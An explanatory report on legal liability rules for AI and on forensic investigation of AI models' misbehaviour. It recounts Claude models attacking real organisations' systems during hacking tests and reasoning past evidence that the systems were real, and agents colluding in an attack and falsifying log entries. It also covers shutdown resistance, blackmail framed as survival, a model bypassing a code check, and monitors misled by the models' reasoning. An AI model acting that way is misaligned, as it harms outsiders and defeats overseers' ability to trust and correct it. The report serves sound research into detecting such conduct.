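Companies may not keep such records voluntarily, especially if the records could help someone sue them. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, hiring and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

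The EU AI Act would not have helped much with either crash, even if they had happened in Europe, because it leaves cars mostly to separate vehicle-safety rules. It also lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras with a database. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. Logs for other systems must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, but the Act does not list intermediate outputs or settings.

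The six-month minimum is also short compared with how long disputes last. The victims in Key Largo obtained the snapshot five and a half years after the crash. A company could delete its logs after six months, comply with Articles 19 and 26, and still be unable to explain a decision when somebody sued.

### When the maker cannot explain

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives companies more reason to keep records longer. It covers products, including software and AI systems, that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive continues to cover older products. People generally have three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible. A company's liability usually ends ten years after it put the product on the market.

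Suppose a self-driving car sold in 2027 fails to brake and injures a cyclist. If she sues the maker, she must still prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused her injury. If she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, Article 9 lets the court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, so a file that only the maker's engineers can read may not be enough.

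If the maker fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the car was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the cyclist shows that the car did not meet a mandatory safety requirement designed to prevent this kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. According to the directive's preamble, leaving out logging equipment that the law requires can count as failing to meet a safety requirement. If she establishes a defect and her injury is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.

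The maker might instead hand over everything it has without anyone being able to tell why the car didn't brake. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the cyclist to prove that the car was defective or that the defect caused her injury, she only has to show that the unproven point is likely, and the court must then presume it. She does not have to explain how the AI works to show that proving her case is too difficult.

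The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, but it needs evidence about what the car did. Normally, if nobody can explain a decision, the person who has to prove the defect loses, but under the directive the maker may have to pay because it cannot show that its product worked properly.

These rules might have changed the dispute in Key Largo. Bloom did not find that Tesla had intentionally withheld the snapshot, and the victims recovered only their costs for that failure. Article 10 does not mention intent, so a European court could apparently presume a defect even if the company had simply failed to find its own data. Under Article 13, a company's liability to the victim does not shrink because someone else, such as a distracted driver, contributed to the harm. A company in Tesla's position could therefore owe the victims full compensation instead of 33 per cent, although it might recover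 some of it from the driver. The directive does not provide for punitive damages.

The directive has a gap because a maker can disclose only the evidence it holds. If it lawfully recorded very little, it isn't withholding anything, and the cyclist would have to show from other evidence that a defect was likely. A maker that expects its logs to hurt its case may prefer to keep few of them, although it would struggle to rebut a presumption without them.

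The directive also covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. A wrongly refused loan, an unfair dismissal by software or discrimination does not count by itself. People in those situations still have to rely on other legal rights, such as the right to an explanation that CK used against Dun & Bradstreet. They also get no presumption that the software was defective if the company cannot explain what the software did.

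## Anthropic's investigation of Claude's intrusions into real systems

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic had to explain why its Claude models had entered real organisations' computer systems without permission. Language models write out their reasoning as they work and will answer questions about it later, which seems to put investigators in a better position than in the Uber case, where the car's software left a log but could not be questioned. Anthropic's first explanation relied largely on what the models had written. Six weeks later the company withdrew it and gave another, based partly on rerunning the models from saved points in the record.

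### Four incidents

All four incidents happened during tests of hacking skill, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each test, the model had to find a piece of data hidden in a practice network. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open, and Claude entered systems whose owners had nothing to do with the test. The incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and a research model that Anthropic uses internally. The seven runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours each.

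Anthropic had transcripts, which are step-by-step records of what a model read, wrote and did, and it could still run the models, but finding the right transcripts was harder. The company disclosed three incidents on 30 July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, staff found a batch of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

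### Two explanations

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. On 9 September, Anthropic said it had been too confident about the models' beliefs, because its only evidence for them was the models' own statements. It now blames the models' biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on) and recklessness (a readiness to keep pursuing a task even when that could do harm).

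What Anthropic has to fix depends on which explanation is correct. If Claude had good reason to think that the systems were simulated, closing the internet connection would be enough. If Claude explained away good evidence that they were real, Anthropic also has to fix the model, because the same fault could cause harm in work where Claude is supposed to be online.

### What the model wrote at the time

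Anthropic investigated mainly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before it answers or acts. Most of the investigation concerned Mythos 5, whose run worried the company most. Mythos 5's reasoning usually described the internet as a simulation. When it did raise the possibility that a step might affect the real internet, it soon gave arguments against that possibility and dismissed it.

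To find out whether the model could have recognised that the systems were real, the investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run in isolation. A tool output is what the model receives after it acts, such as the contents of a page it has opened. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the outputs probably came from real systems. In its reasoning during the original run, the model had clearly treated only about 1 per cent as signs of the real internet. It had described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27 per cent.

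The two figures measure slightly different things. The copies were answering a direct question, while the original model mentioned the matter only when it came up. The copies also had not seen the instructions, which stated that there was no internet access. A model that relies on those instructions has some reason to doubt that a system is real.

A made-up calculation shows how far that excuse goes. Suppose the instructions justify odds of 99 to 1 that the internet is simulated, and each new sign of reality is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Then:

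odds that it is real after n signs = (1/99) × 4ⁿ

After four signs, the odds that the internet is real are 256 to 99, or a 72 per cent chance, and Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions in which it could have seen such signs. The calculation assumes that the signs are independent and that a simulation would seldom produce them. A very good simulation would produce most of them, so the multiplier would be close to 1 and the odds would barely change. But a model that thinks it may be in a very good simulation can test for that, and Mythos 5 never did so systematically.

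The research model did run such tests, which makes its case a fairer comparison. While it was trying to settle the question, its reasoning treated 31 per cent of the evidence as signs of a real system. A separate copy that saw each piece of evidence alone treated 66 per cent that way. The bias seems real, but smaller than it appears from the figures for Mythos 5.

A chain of thought can also mislead its readers. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through an automated monitor, built on another Claude model, that looks for sabotage and unusual recklessness. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions. When the investigators removed the chain of thought, leaving only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated had swayed the monitor, much as they had swayed Anthropic's staff in July. Removing the reasoning does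 not always help, though, because the monitor caught the research model only through passages in which that model acknowledged the harm.

Models can also omit things that influenced them from their chain of thought. This may become a bigger problem, since *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

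### Questioning the model at a saved point

In the second technique, the investigator chooses any point in the event, cuts the transcript off there, adds a question as if a person had interrupted, and lets the model answer. The investigator can repeat this as often as necessary, and each new attempt starts from the same point with no trace of earlier questions.

Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its harmful plan, the model acknowledged in about 88 per cent of its answers that they might. The figure dropped to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was close to zero when the model carried out the plan, around action 1,400, although the evidence had not become weaker. It then rose to about 40 per cent after a compaction, which replaces the earlier part of an overlong transcript with a shorter version. This suggests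 that the model's own accumulated text had been shaping its answers.

The wording of a question also affected the answers. Acknowledgements of possible harm rose from 13 to 27 per cent when the investigators described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. When the model admitted some chance of harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated, and it stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7 per cent. Anthropic points out that at least one of two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report, but the contradiction doesn't show which one.

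Opus 4.7 changed its answer even more readily. It said that it had permission to enter the system in 75 per cent of answers. When the investigators asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's working system, the model conceded every time that it did not. The follow-up question may have made the model consider something it had overlooked, or it may have signalled which answer the investigators wanted.

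Another result makes confessions look less valuable. The investigators gave the same transcripts to models that had not been involved. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, admitted nearly every time that the reasoning in Mythos 5's transcript was biased, as if the reasoning were its own. Mythos 5 admitted it about 23 per cent of the time. Opus 5 had not taken the actions in the transcript, so it could not have been remembering its reasons for them. A model can therefore produce a convincing admission just by reading the record.

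### Editing the record and running it again

Resampling avoids asking the model about itself. The investigator changes something in the transcript, runs the model from that point many times, and counts how often it takes the action in question:

effect of the edit = P(action | edited transcript) − P(action | original transcript)

This is like resubmitting a loan application with one item changed. The investigator needs many runs because a language model's output is partly random, so the same transcript can lead to different actions.

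If Mythos 5 acted because it believed that its surroundings were simulated, as July's explanation held, then stronger signs of reality should have made it hold back. To test this, the investigators added such signs just before the model committed to its harmful plan. The share of runs in which it reasoned that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model went on to act outside the test's boundaries in about 45 per cent of runs with or without the added signs. In one run it noted that the system looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and wrote that it was "proceeding regardless".

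These results count heavily against the July explanation but don't rule it out. A run counted towards the 88 per cent if the model wrote that the target *might* be real, so it could still have been relying on the chance that it wasn't. The investigators' next edit supports this reading. They added a line stating that the system was on the public internet and was not a replica, and the model then never continued by its original route, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way of doing the same thing. The model's belief about whether the target was real therefore did affect its actions, but only once the record was unambiguous.

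The finding that the signs of reality made no difference also depends on the number of runs. If researchers ran a model 20 times after each version of a transcript, and the true rate of harmful action was 45 per cent, chance alone would often produce rates from about 25 to 65 per cent. The experiment could therefore easily miss an edit that lowered the rate to 35 per cent. The jump from 11 to 88 per cent is far too large to be due to chance.

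Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 kept going partly because it had already started. The investigators tested this by inserting a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task.

| Position of the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped at once |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the next action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

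Three turns is a very short time in a run of more than 1,800 actions, so the instructions at the start of a long task may have little effect by the end. This matters to anyone who wants to defend an agent's conduct by citing the instructions it received.

A separate investigation reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5, which had also taken unauthorised actions against outsiders during the AI Security Institute's own tests in July 2026. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the model in simulated copies of the original test. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar behaviour, though less often.

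### When stopping was luck

Near the end of the original transcript, the research model recognised the name of a real company, declared it off limits and stopped. When the investigators reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it backed away in only 5.5 per cent of runs. Someone who had read only the original transcript would probably have concluded, wrongly, that this model usually stops when it recognises a real victim.

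The investigators could not determine whether the model's successive decisions to stop or carry on were independent, and the chance of it stopping in a longer run depends on this. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of ending in a stop, the chance of stopping within 20 stretches would be 1 − 0.945²⁰, or about 68 per cent. If the decisions are closely linked, so that a model that has carried on once will keep carrying on, the chance might stay near 5.5 per cent however long the run lasts.

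The investigators also inserted sentences into the model's own reasoning. The model always backed away when the sentence said the systems were real, and never when it said they were simulated. With a neutral sentence, it backed away 14 per cent of the time, up from 5.5 per cent without one. This control suggests that an interruption may slightly change a model's behaviour whatever it says.

When the task instructions were changed to allow the research model to end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its intended target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit its own broken task eight times, but the command did not work. An explanation of why these models went looking for other targets should therefore cover the design of the test as well as the models.

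Opus 4.7 had a different reason. It wrote that it was dealing with a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. With the transcript unedited, it went on to use the company's system in about 69 per cent of runs. Adding further evidence that the company was real barely changed the rate, to 67 per cent. A notice in the system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 per cent, and a direct instruction to stay away cut it to zero.

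| Model | How it described its targets | Edit with little effect | Edit with a large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | Signs that the systems were real | An outright statement that they were real |
| Research model | Simulated, until it recognised a company | A neutral sentence in its reasoning | Permission to give up |
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Evidence that the company was real | A notice that it had no permission |

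The single explanation given in July for all three incidents was therefore too general as well as too confident. The table also shows why an investigator has to guess the right question before running the experiment. If Anthropic had tested Opus 4.7 only with signs that the systems were real, it would have found no effect and might have concluded that nothing would stop the model.

Resampling restarts the model partway through a transcript that already contains bad behaviour, so the model may simply continue the pattern. Anthropic also used language models to classify most of the results, and its staff could not check them all. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than the individual percentages, because classification errors can affect each condition in the same proportion. If a classifier misses one harmful action in five, for example, true rates of 50 and 25 per cent will appear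 as 40 and 20, but the first will still be twice the second.

### Reading the activations

None of these experiments shows whether Mythos 5 had doubts that it did not write down. Anthropic looked for such doubts by using two tools to examine the model's activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes text.

The template lens, or T-lens, scores an activation against single words. To build the template for "perhaps", researchers take many passages that contain the word, record the model's activations just before it appears, and average them:

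m(w) = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations recorded before n appearances of the word w. The researchers then measure how closely a new activation resembles m(w). A high score for "perhaps" suggests that the model is representing something like uncertainty, even if it then writes "certainly".

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a paragraph of English. The paragraph gives much more detail than a score for one word, but the tool can confabulate, producing a plausible description of something that isn't there. Anthropic therefore gives more weight to cases where both tools point to similar concepts.

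The T-lens showed slightly more signs of uncertainty than usual when Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6 per cent of positions in those sentences, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar text. For 44 of 234 actions (19 per cent) where the model explicitly mentioned a simulation, the NLA descriptions indicated that something was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did.

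The 19 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool produces the same description when a system really is simulated. Its meaning is also uncertain because an activation might record that a page looks real without the model having concluded that it is.

The investigators also looked for signs that the model was making excuses. They found stable signs in 103 of 2,430 answers (4 per cent) in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless. The tool's descriptions included phrases such as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing out such a justification at the time, so the tool may only have described the visible text. A comparison for the research model was slightly more informative. The signs appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack real targets and then carried on, but the investigators found no reliable signs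 in answers where it accepted that the targets were real and chose to stop.

Anthropic calls the activation evidence inconclusive on its own and says it only weakly suggests that Mythos 5's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. That seems right. The case against July's explanation rests on the reruns and the inconsistent answers, and would be almost as strong without the activations. Only someone with access to the model's internals can produce or check the activation evidence, which is the most important thing about it for an auditor or a court.

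### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic searched its training records to find out why Mythos 5's reasoning was biased, but did not find a single root cause.

One possible cause was reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. If this stage had rewarded biased reasoning, it should have become more common as training went on. Instead, mild forms fell from 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's attempts early in this stage to 2.0 per cent late in it. In about 0.025 per cent of attempts, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its surroundings were simulated. This was true, since many training tasks use imitation websites. Anthropic suggests that this may have made its models more likely to assume they were in a simulation whenever they were unsure.

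Anthropic found one decision that probably made things worse. It had prepared a few training tasks in which something legitimately blocks the way and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. Staff worried that the tasks made the model lazy and found the version without them much more usable, so Anthropic released that version. It now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 with a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

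This explanation has the clearest practical use, because it concerns a choice that people made and can make differently. It is also a global explanation. It explains why Mythos 5 was more likely to reason badly than it might have been, but it can't establish whether the other version would have behaved well in this particular run.

As in Tempe, the main cause depends on the comparison being made. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the network had been closed, as intended. A more cautious model might also have avoided them. The company has since tightened its monitoring, set security requirements for outside partners, removed or repaired flawed training tasks and added similar situations to its pre-release tests.

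### What a replay needs

Anthropic could rerun its models from saved points because it had kept the transcripts and the models. Whether that is enough depends on how far the rerun has to go. An agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, works in a loop:

1. The model chooses an action aₜ, with probabilities that depend on hₜ, everything in front of it at step t.
2. The outside world, in its current state sₜ, returns an output oₜ.
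3. The model's record becomes hₜ₊₁ = (hₜ, aₜ, oₜ), and the loop starts again.

To rerun a single action, an investigator needs only the record hₜ, the exact version of the model, and the settings that control its randomness. The record must match the input the model received. If compaction replaced the first thousand steps with a shorter version, the investigator needs that version as well as the full log. To rerun several actions, the investigator also needs the state of the world and a way to produce its responses to the model's actions.

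In a hypothetical case, an insurer's agent refuses a storm damage claim at step 40, after reading the customer's file and looking up the wind speed on a weather website. By the time the customer disputes the decision six months later, the insurer has added letters to the file, so the agent will read something different when rerun unless someone saved the earlier version. The website may also have corrected its figures. The investigator can replay the website's original reply, but only if the agent asks about the same place and date. If the edited transcript leads the agent to ask about the neighbouring town, there is no recorded reply to replay.

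The investigator must then choose between consulting the live website and making up an answer. The live site may have changed, and using some real services, such as one that sends payments, would have new effects in the world. Anthropic had another Claude model invent the outputs. Anthropic acknowledges that neither these outputs nor its own edits could perfectly reproduce the original conditions, so the model being investigated may have behaved differently.

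Anthropic also built full simulations of the situation and ran its models through them from the start. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, two newer models. But whenever the newer models did something harmful, they had first said that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right. Because that is true in any simulation, such tests can compare models but are weaker evidence of what any of them would do to a real company. The AI Security Institute's investigators, Järviniemi and colleagues, however, recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

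### How much outsiders could see

Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models caused the incidents. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check the company's quotations and look for passages it overlooked, but they cannot use the transcript to check the activation results.

Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The agreement allows METR to see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic staff to share confidential information with it. It runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026, so Anthropic's second explanation still lacks an outside check.

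METR's other work shows how much such arrangements can vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from a document Anthropic had written. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more internal evidence, but Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose this and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

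The closest comparison is an investigation at OpenAI. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated on OpenAI's premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they could establish in that time.

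| Investigation | Main evidence | Company's control over the published text |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues, at Anthropic | One internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
| METR on the pace of research, at Anthropic | Internal evidence, much of it confidential | Redacted most of the key evidence |
| Wijk and colleagues, at OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages and talks with nine researchers | Could redact non-public information, and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 |

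The two sides agreed on seven questions, on matters such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Wijk and colleagues' scope did not include whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were any good. Their report is therefore much stronger on what happened than on why these models were disposed to do it.

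They also couldn't use two of Anthropic's techniques for most of the agents. About 95 per cent were copies of an internal research model that neither the investigators nor, according to OpenAI, its own researchers could run, so nobody could question the model at a saved point or see what it would have done after an edited message. The investigators had to rely mainly on its chain of thought and messages, the kind of evidence that had misled Anthropic in July.

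OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, it provided a broader set of 1,196, and they revised their report substantially. They estimate that they eventually received a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. Most of the transcripts lacked some material, and about 7 per cent contained entries that the agents had falsified. All the falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Logs are usually the most reliable evidence of what software did, as in the Uber crash, but this depends on the software being unable to write to its own log.

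The three investigators could not have read all this in six days, so they spent about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits on having AI agents read it for them. They found these assistants unreliable and often too charitable towards the agents under study. The assistants were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the assistants lying, but doubt they would have noticed a lie. They checked samples by hand and are less confident in their account than they would be for a simpler incident.

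They took no payment from OpenAI apart from the credits, and they stand by their conclusions. But they acknowledge that they knew a harsh experience might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction. A court or regulator would not have this concern if it could order a company to hand over its transcripts and keep its models available.

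## Experiments that check explanations of language models

Both of Anthropic's explanations of the Claude incidents fitted the transcripts, so the company had to rerun the models to choose between them. Researchers rarely know the true cause of a language model's behaviour, so they cannot check an explanation against it, but they can test whether the explanation predicts what the model does when its input changes. The measure of faithfulness that Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed works the same way, but an explanation of a language model is usually a sentence, not a formula, so someone first has to work out what it predicts.

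### A misread line of code

A user asked Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second number. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. If the names "max" and "min" caused the mistake, renaming them should prevent it. With the names changed to "a" and "b" and the rest of the code unchanged, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses.

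Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found this example with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated procedure with four steps:

1. Run the model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations.
2. Have a second model pick out surprising behaviour and write a yes-or-no question that detects it.
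3. Have an AI agent run 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each one it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and counts how many show the behaviour.
4. Have a judge, also a language model, score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

An investigation costs about $2. Some of the causes were instructions that a business might write when it sets up a chatbot. One model invented a file name because its instructions required it to reply with a command and "NO other text". Without that rule, the model reported that the file was missing. A business could fix such a problem by changing the instructions, without knowing anything about the model's internals.

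Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits. They do not assume the agent's written explanations are correct, because many probably leave out a cause or get one partly wrong.

### Three tools that did not help

They then used these effects to test three tools that read a model's activations. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic used on the Claude incidents, describes activations in English. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many features, few of which are active at once, and researchers give each feature a short label.

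In the test, a predictor (another language model) read a transcript and a description of one edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. Edits counted as effective if they had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if they had changed it by at most 15. Some predictors could also consult one of the tools up to five times. Each score below is the chance that a predictor rated a random effective edit above a random ineffective one, so guessing would score 0.5.

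| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript. The NLA's output usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but it stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 3 of 479 effective edits.

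The NLA's descriptions could also suggest a believable but false cause. When a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name was the default setting of a different tool listed in the prompt, and changing that default removed the behaviour. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions were full of famous streamers. With these descriptions, the predictor concluded that the default did not matter, although it had slightly favoured the right answer when given only the transcript.

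Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons the result may not carry over to real investigations. Anyone who can run the model could answer the test questions by making the edit, but investigators mostly use the tools when they have no such check. Most of the behaviours were simple, and a more sophisticated one, such as writing code to fool a grader, may leave clearer signs in the activations. Investigators also tend to focus on unusually specific readings, and they often want to know what a model believed rather than what an edit would do.

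Learning that a model believed it had permission to bypass a safeguard is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed it without that belief. That is a prediction about how the model would behave if the belief were edited out. Karvonen and colleagues therefore regard causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. They also recommend that investigators separate what a tool revealed from what anyone could have read in the transcript, which a court would need to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

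### When a person has only one response

Someone who receives a single answer from a chatbot cannot run the model 30 more times to find out what influenced it. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) treats rerunning the model without a piece of information as the reference standard for whether that information influenced the answer, but notes that this takes more computation with every piece tested. Removing a user's suggestion is easy, but removing a tool's output halfway through a long task may change the task itself. The paper instead trains a model to state in one pass what such a rerun would have shown.

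Models that Karvonen and colleagues trained in a similar way became much better at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since used CHIVE to produce training data too. But Karvonen's models do not seem to have relied on private knowledge of themselves. When Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the same data about one of them, the other predicted that model's behaviour just as well. Earlier studies disagree on this point. Until they are reconciled, a model's account of its own decision deserves about as much weight as one from a different model that has studied the same records.

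### Did the model want to survive?

In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that some models sabotaged a command that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda proposed instead that the models did this because they had received conflicting instructions.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda rebuilt the experiment for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to request maths problems one at a time with a command, solve them, and submit its answers at the end. The third problem came with a warning that requesting the next one would shut the machine down, so a model that obeyed could not finish the task. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it requested the next problem immediately, so saving its work first counted as resistance.

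When the model failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the task or save its progress. This suggested editing the instructions to state which one took priority. Some resistance should remain after the edit if the model was trying to survive, but it should disappear if the model had resisted because it could not tell which instruction mattered more.

| What the model was told | Complied at once |
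|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown comes before every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

The result in the third row was decisive for this experiment, and the fourth makes a strong survival drive even less likely. The fifth may be the most informative because it removes the conflict without ordering the model to put shutdown above everything else. A model that mildly preferred to survive but always obeyed emphatic orders would pass the third and fourth tests, but it would have been freer to resist in the fifth.

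Each figure comes from 1,000 runs, so a result of no resistance is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not rule out a mild preference for survival, nor do they claim that their wording would work everywhere. Their wording also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but Palisade's own clarified instructions left some resistance. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Palisade reports on more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Compliance depended on the wording of the instruction and even on where it was placed, and the paper describes the models as subverting the shutdown to complete the task.

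The two groups largely agree about the cause, but it may not be reassuring. One critic of Rajamanoharan and Nanda replied that avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any task, and that a clear order may outweigh the model's reasons for avoiding shutdown without removing them. The experiment cannot resolve this objection, because it shows what the model did once it had a clear order, and developers cannot write one for every situation.

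### Sentences that changed nothing

A model's reasoning can also mention survival without survival affecting its decision. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied a test in which models facing replacement can blackmail a man over an affair. Some models wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" before blackmailing him. The researchers collected 20 blackmailing runs from each of four models and resampled each run 100 times from every sentence.

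Deleting a sentence once is not enough, because the model may write the same thing again two lines later. They therefore kept resampling until the idea had gone from the rest of the reasoning, and compared the outcomes:

importance = D_KL [ p(outcome | idea absent) ‖ p(outcome | sentence present) ]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (D_KL) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. It was about 0.001 to 0.003 for the self-preservation sentences. For comparison, a change in the blackmail rate from 53 to 50 per cent would give about 0.002 if outcomes were counted only as blackmail or no blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. The self-preservation sentences were the easiest kind to remove, usually taking one to four attempts.

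Macar and colleagues conclude that the survival sentences work more like rationalisations than causes. Their evidence about the sentences is convincing, but a motive might still influence a decision without appearing in the text. Another of their experiments shows how. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 runs in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint, then copied the reasoning one sentence at a time into a prompt without the hint. The more they copied, the more often the model chose the professor's answer. The hint had influenced many small steps in the reasoning, none of them obviously wrong.

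Macar and colleagues had a model assess identical résumés under names that suggested a black or white man or woman. Sentences calling the candidate overqualified made rejection much more likely, and the name changed how often the model wrote particular kinds of sentence. An applicant might therefore receive a reason that did lead to the rejection, without learning that the model would have been less likely to give that reason under another name.

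They also found that sentences written by hand, or copied from other runs, usually had much less effect than sentences the model itself could have produced at that point. If an investigator inserts a sentence and sees no change, the reason may be only that the sentence did not fit there.

### Mistake or misconduct?

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026) calls this kind of investigation model forensics. It distinguishes misalignment, where a model knowingly acts against the user's intent, from a mistake, where the model causes harm without realising. It lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have more innocent explanations, including the shutdown case. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after reading defamatory claims about Anthropic. It had apparently mistaken the claims for an attempt to hijack its instructions, and it had been trained to ignore such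 attempts.

*Model Incrimination* (2026), the accompanying research paper, describes a two-step protocol. Investigators read the model's chain of thought to form hypotheses, then change its instructions or surroundings to test each hypothesis's predictions. Since nobody knows the model's true motive, they look for separate experiments that point to the same answer.

One of its cases concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model that was asked to add an automatic check for a certain type of coding error to a software library, then save the change. The library already contained many such errors, so the new check blocked the save. Kimi was supposed to fix the errors, but in 13 per cent of runs it bypassed the check. Its reasoning included remarks that fixing everything would be a lot of work.

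| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi was avoiding effort | With fewer errors to fix, it will take the shortcut less often | It did |
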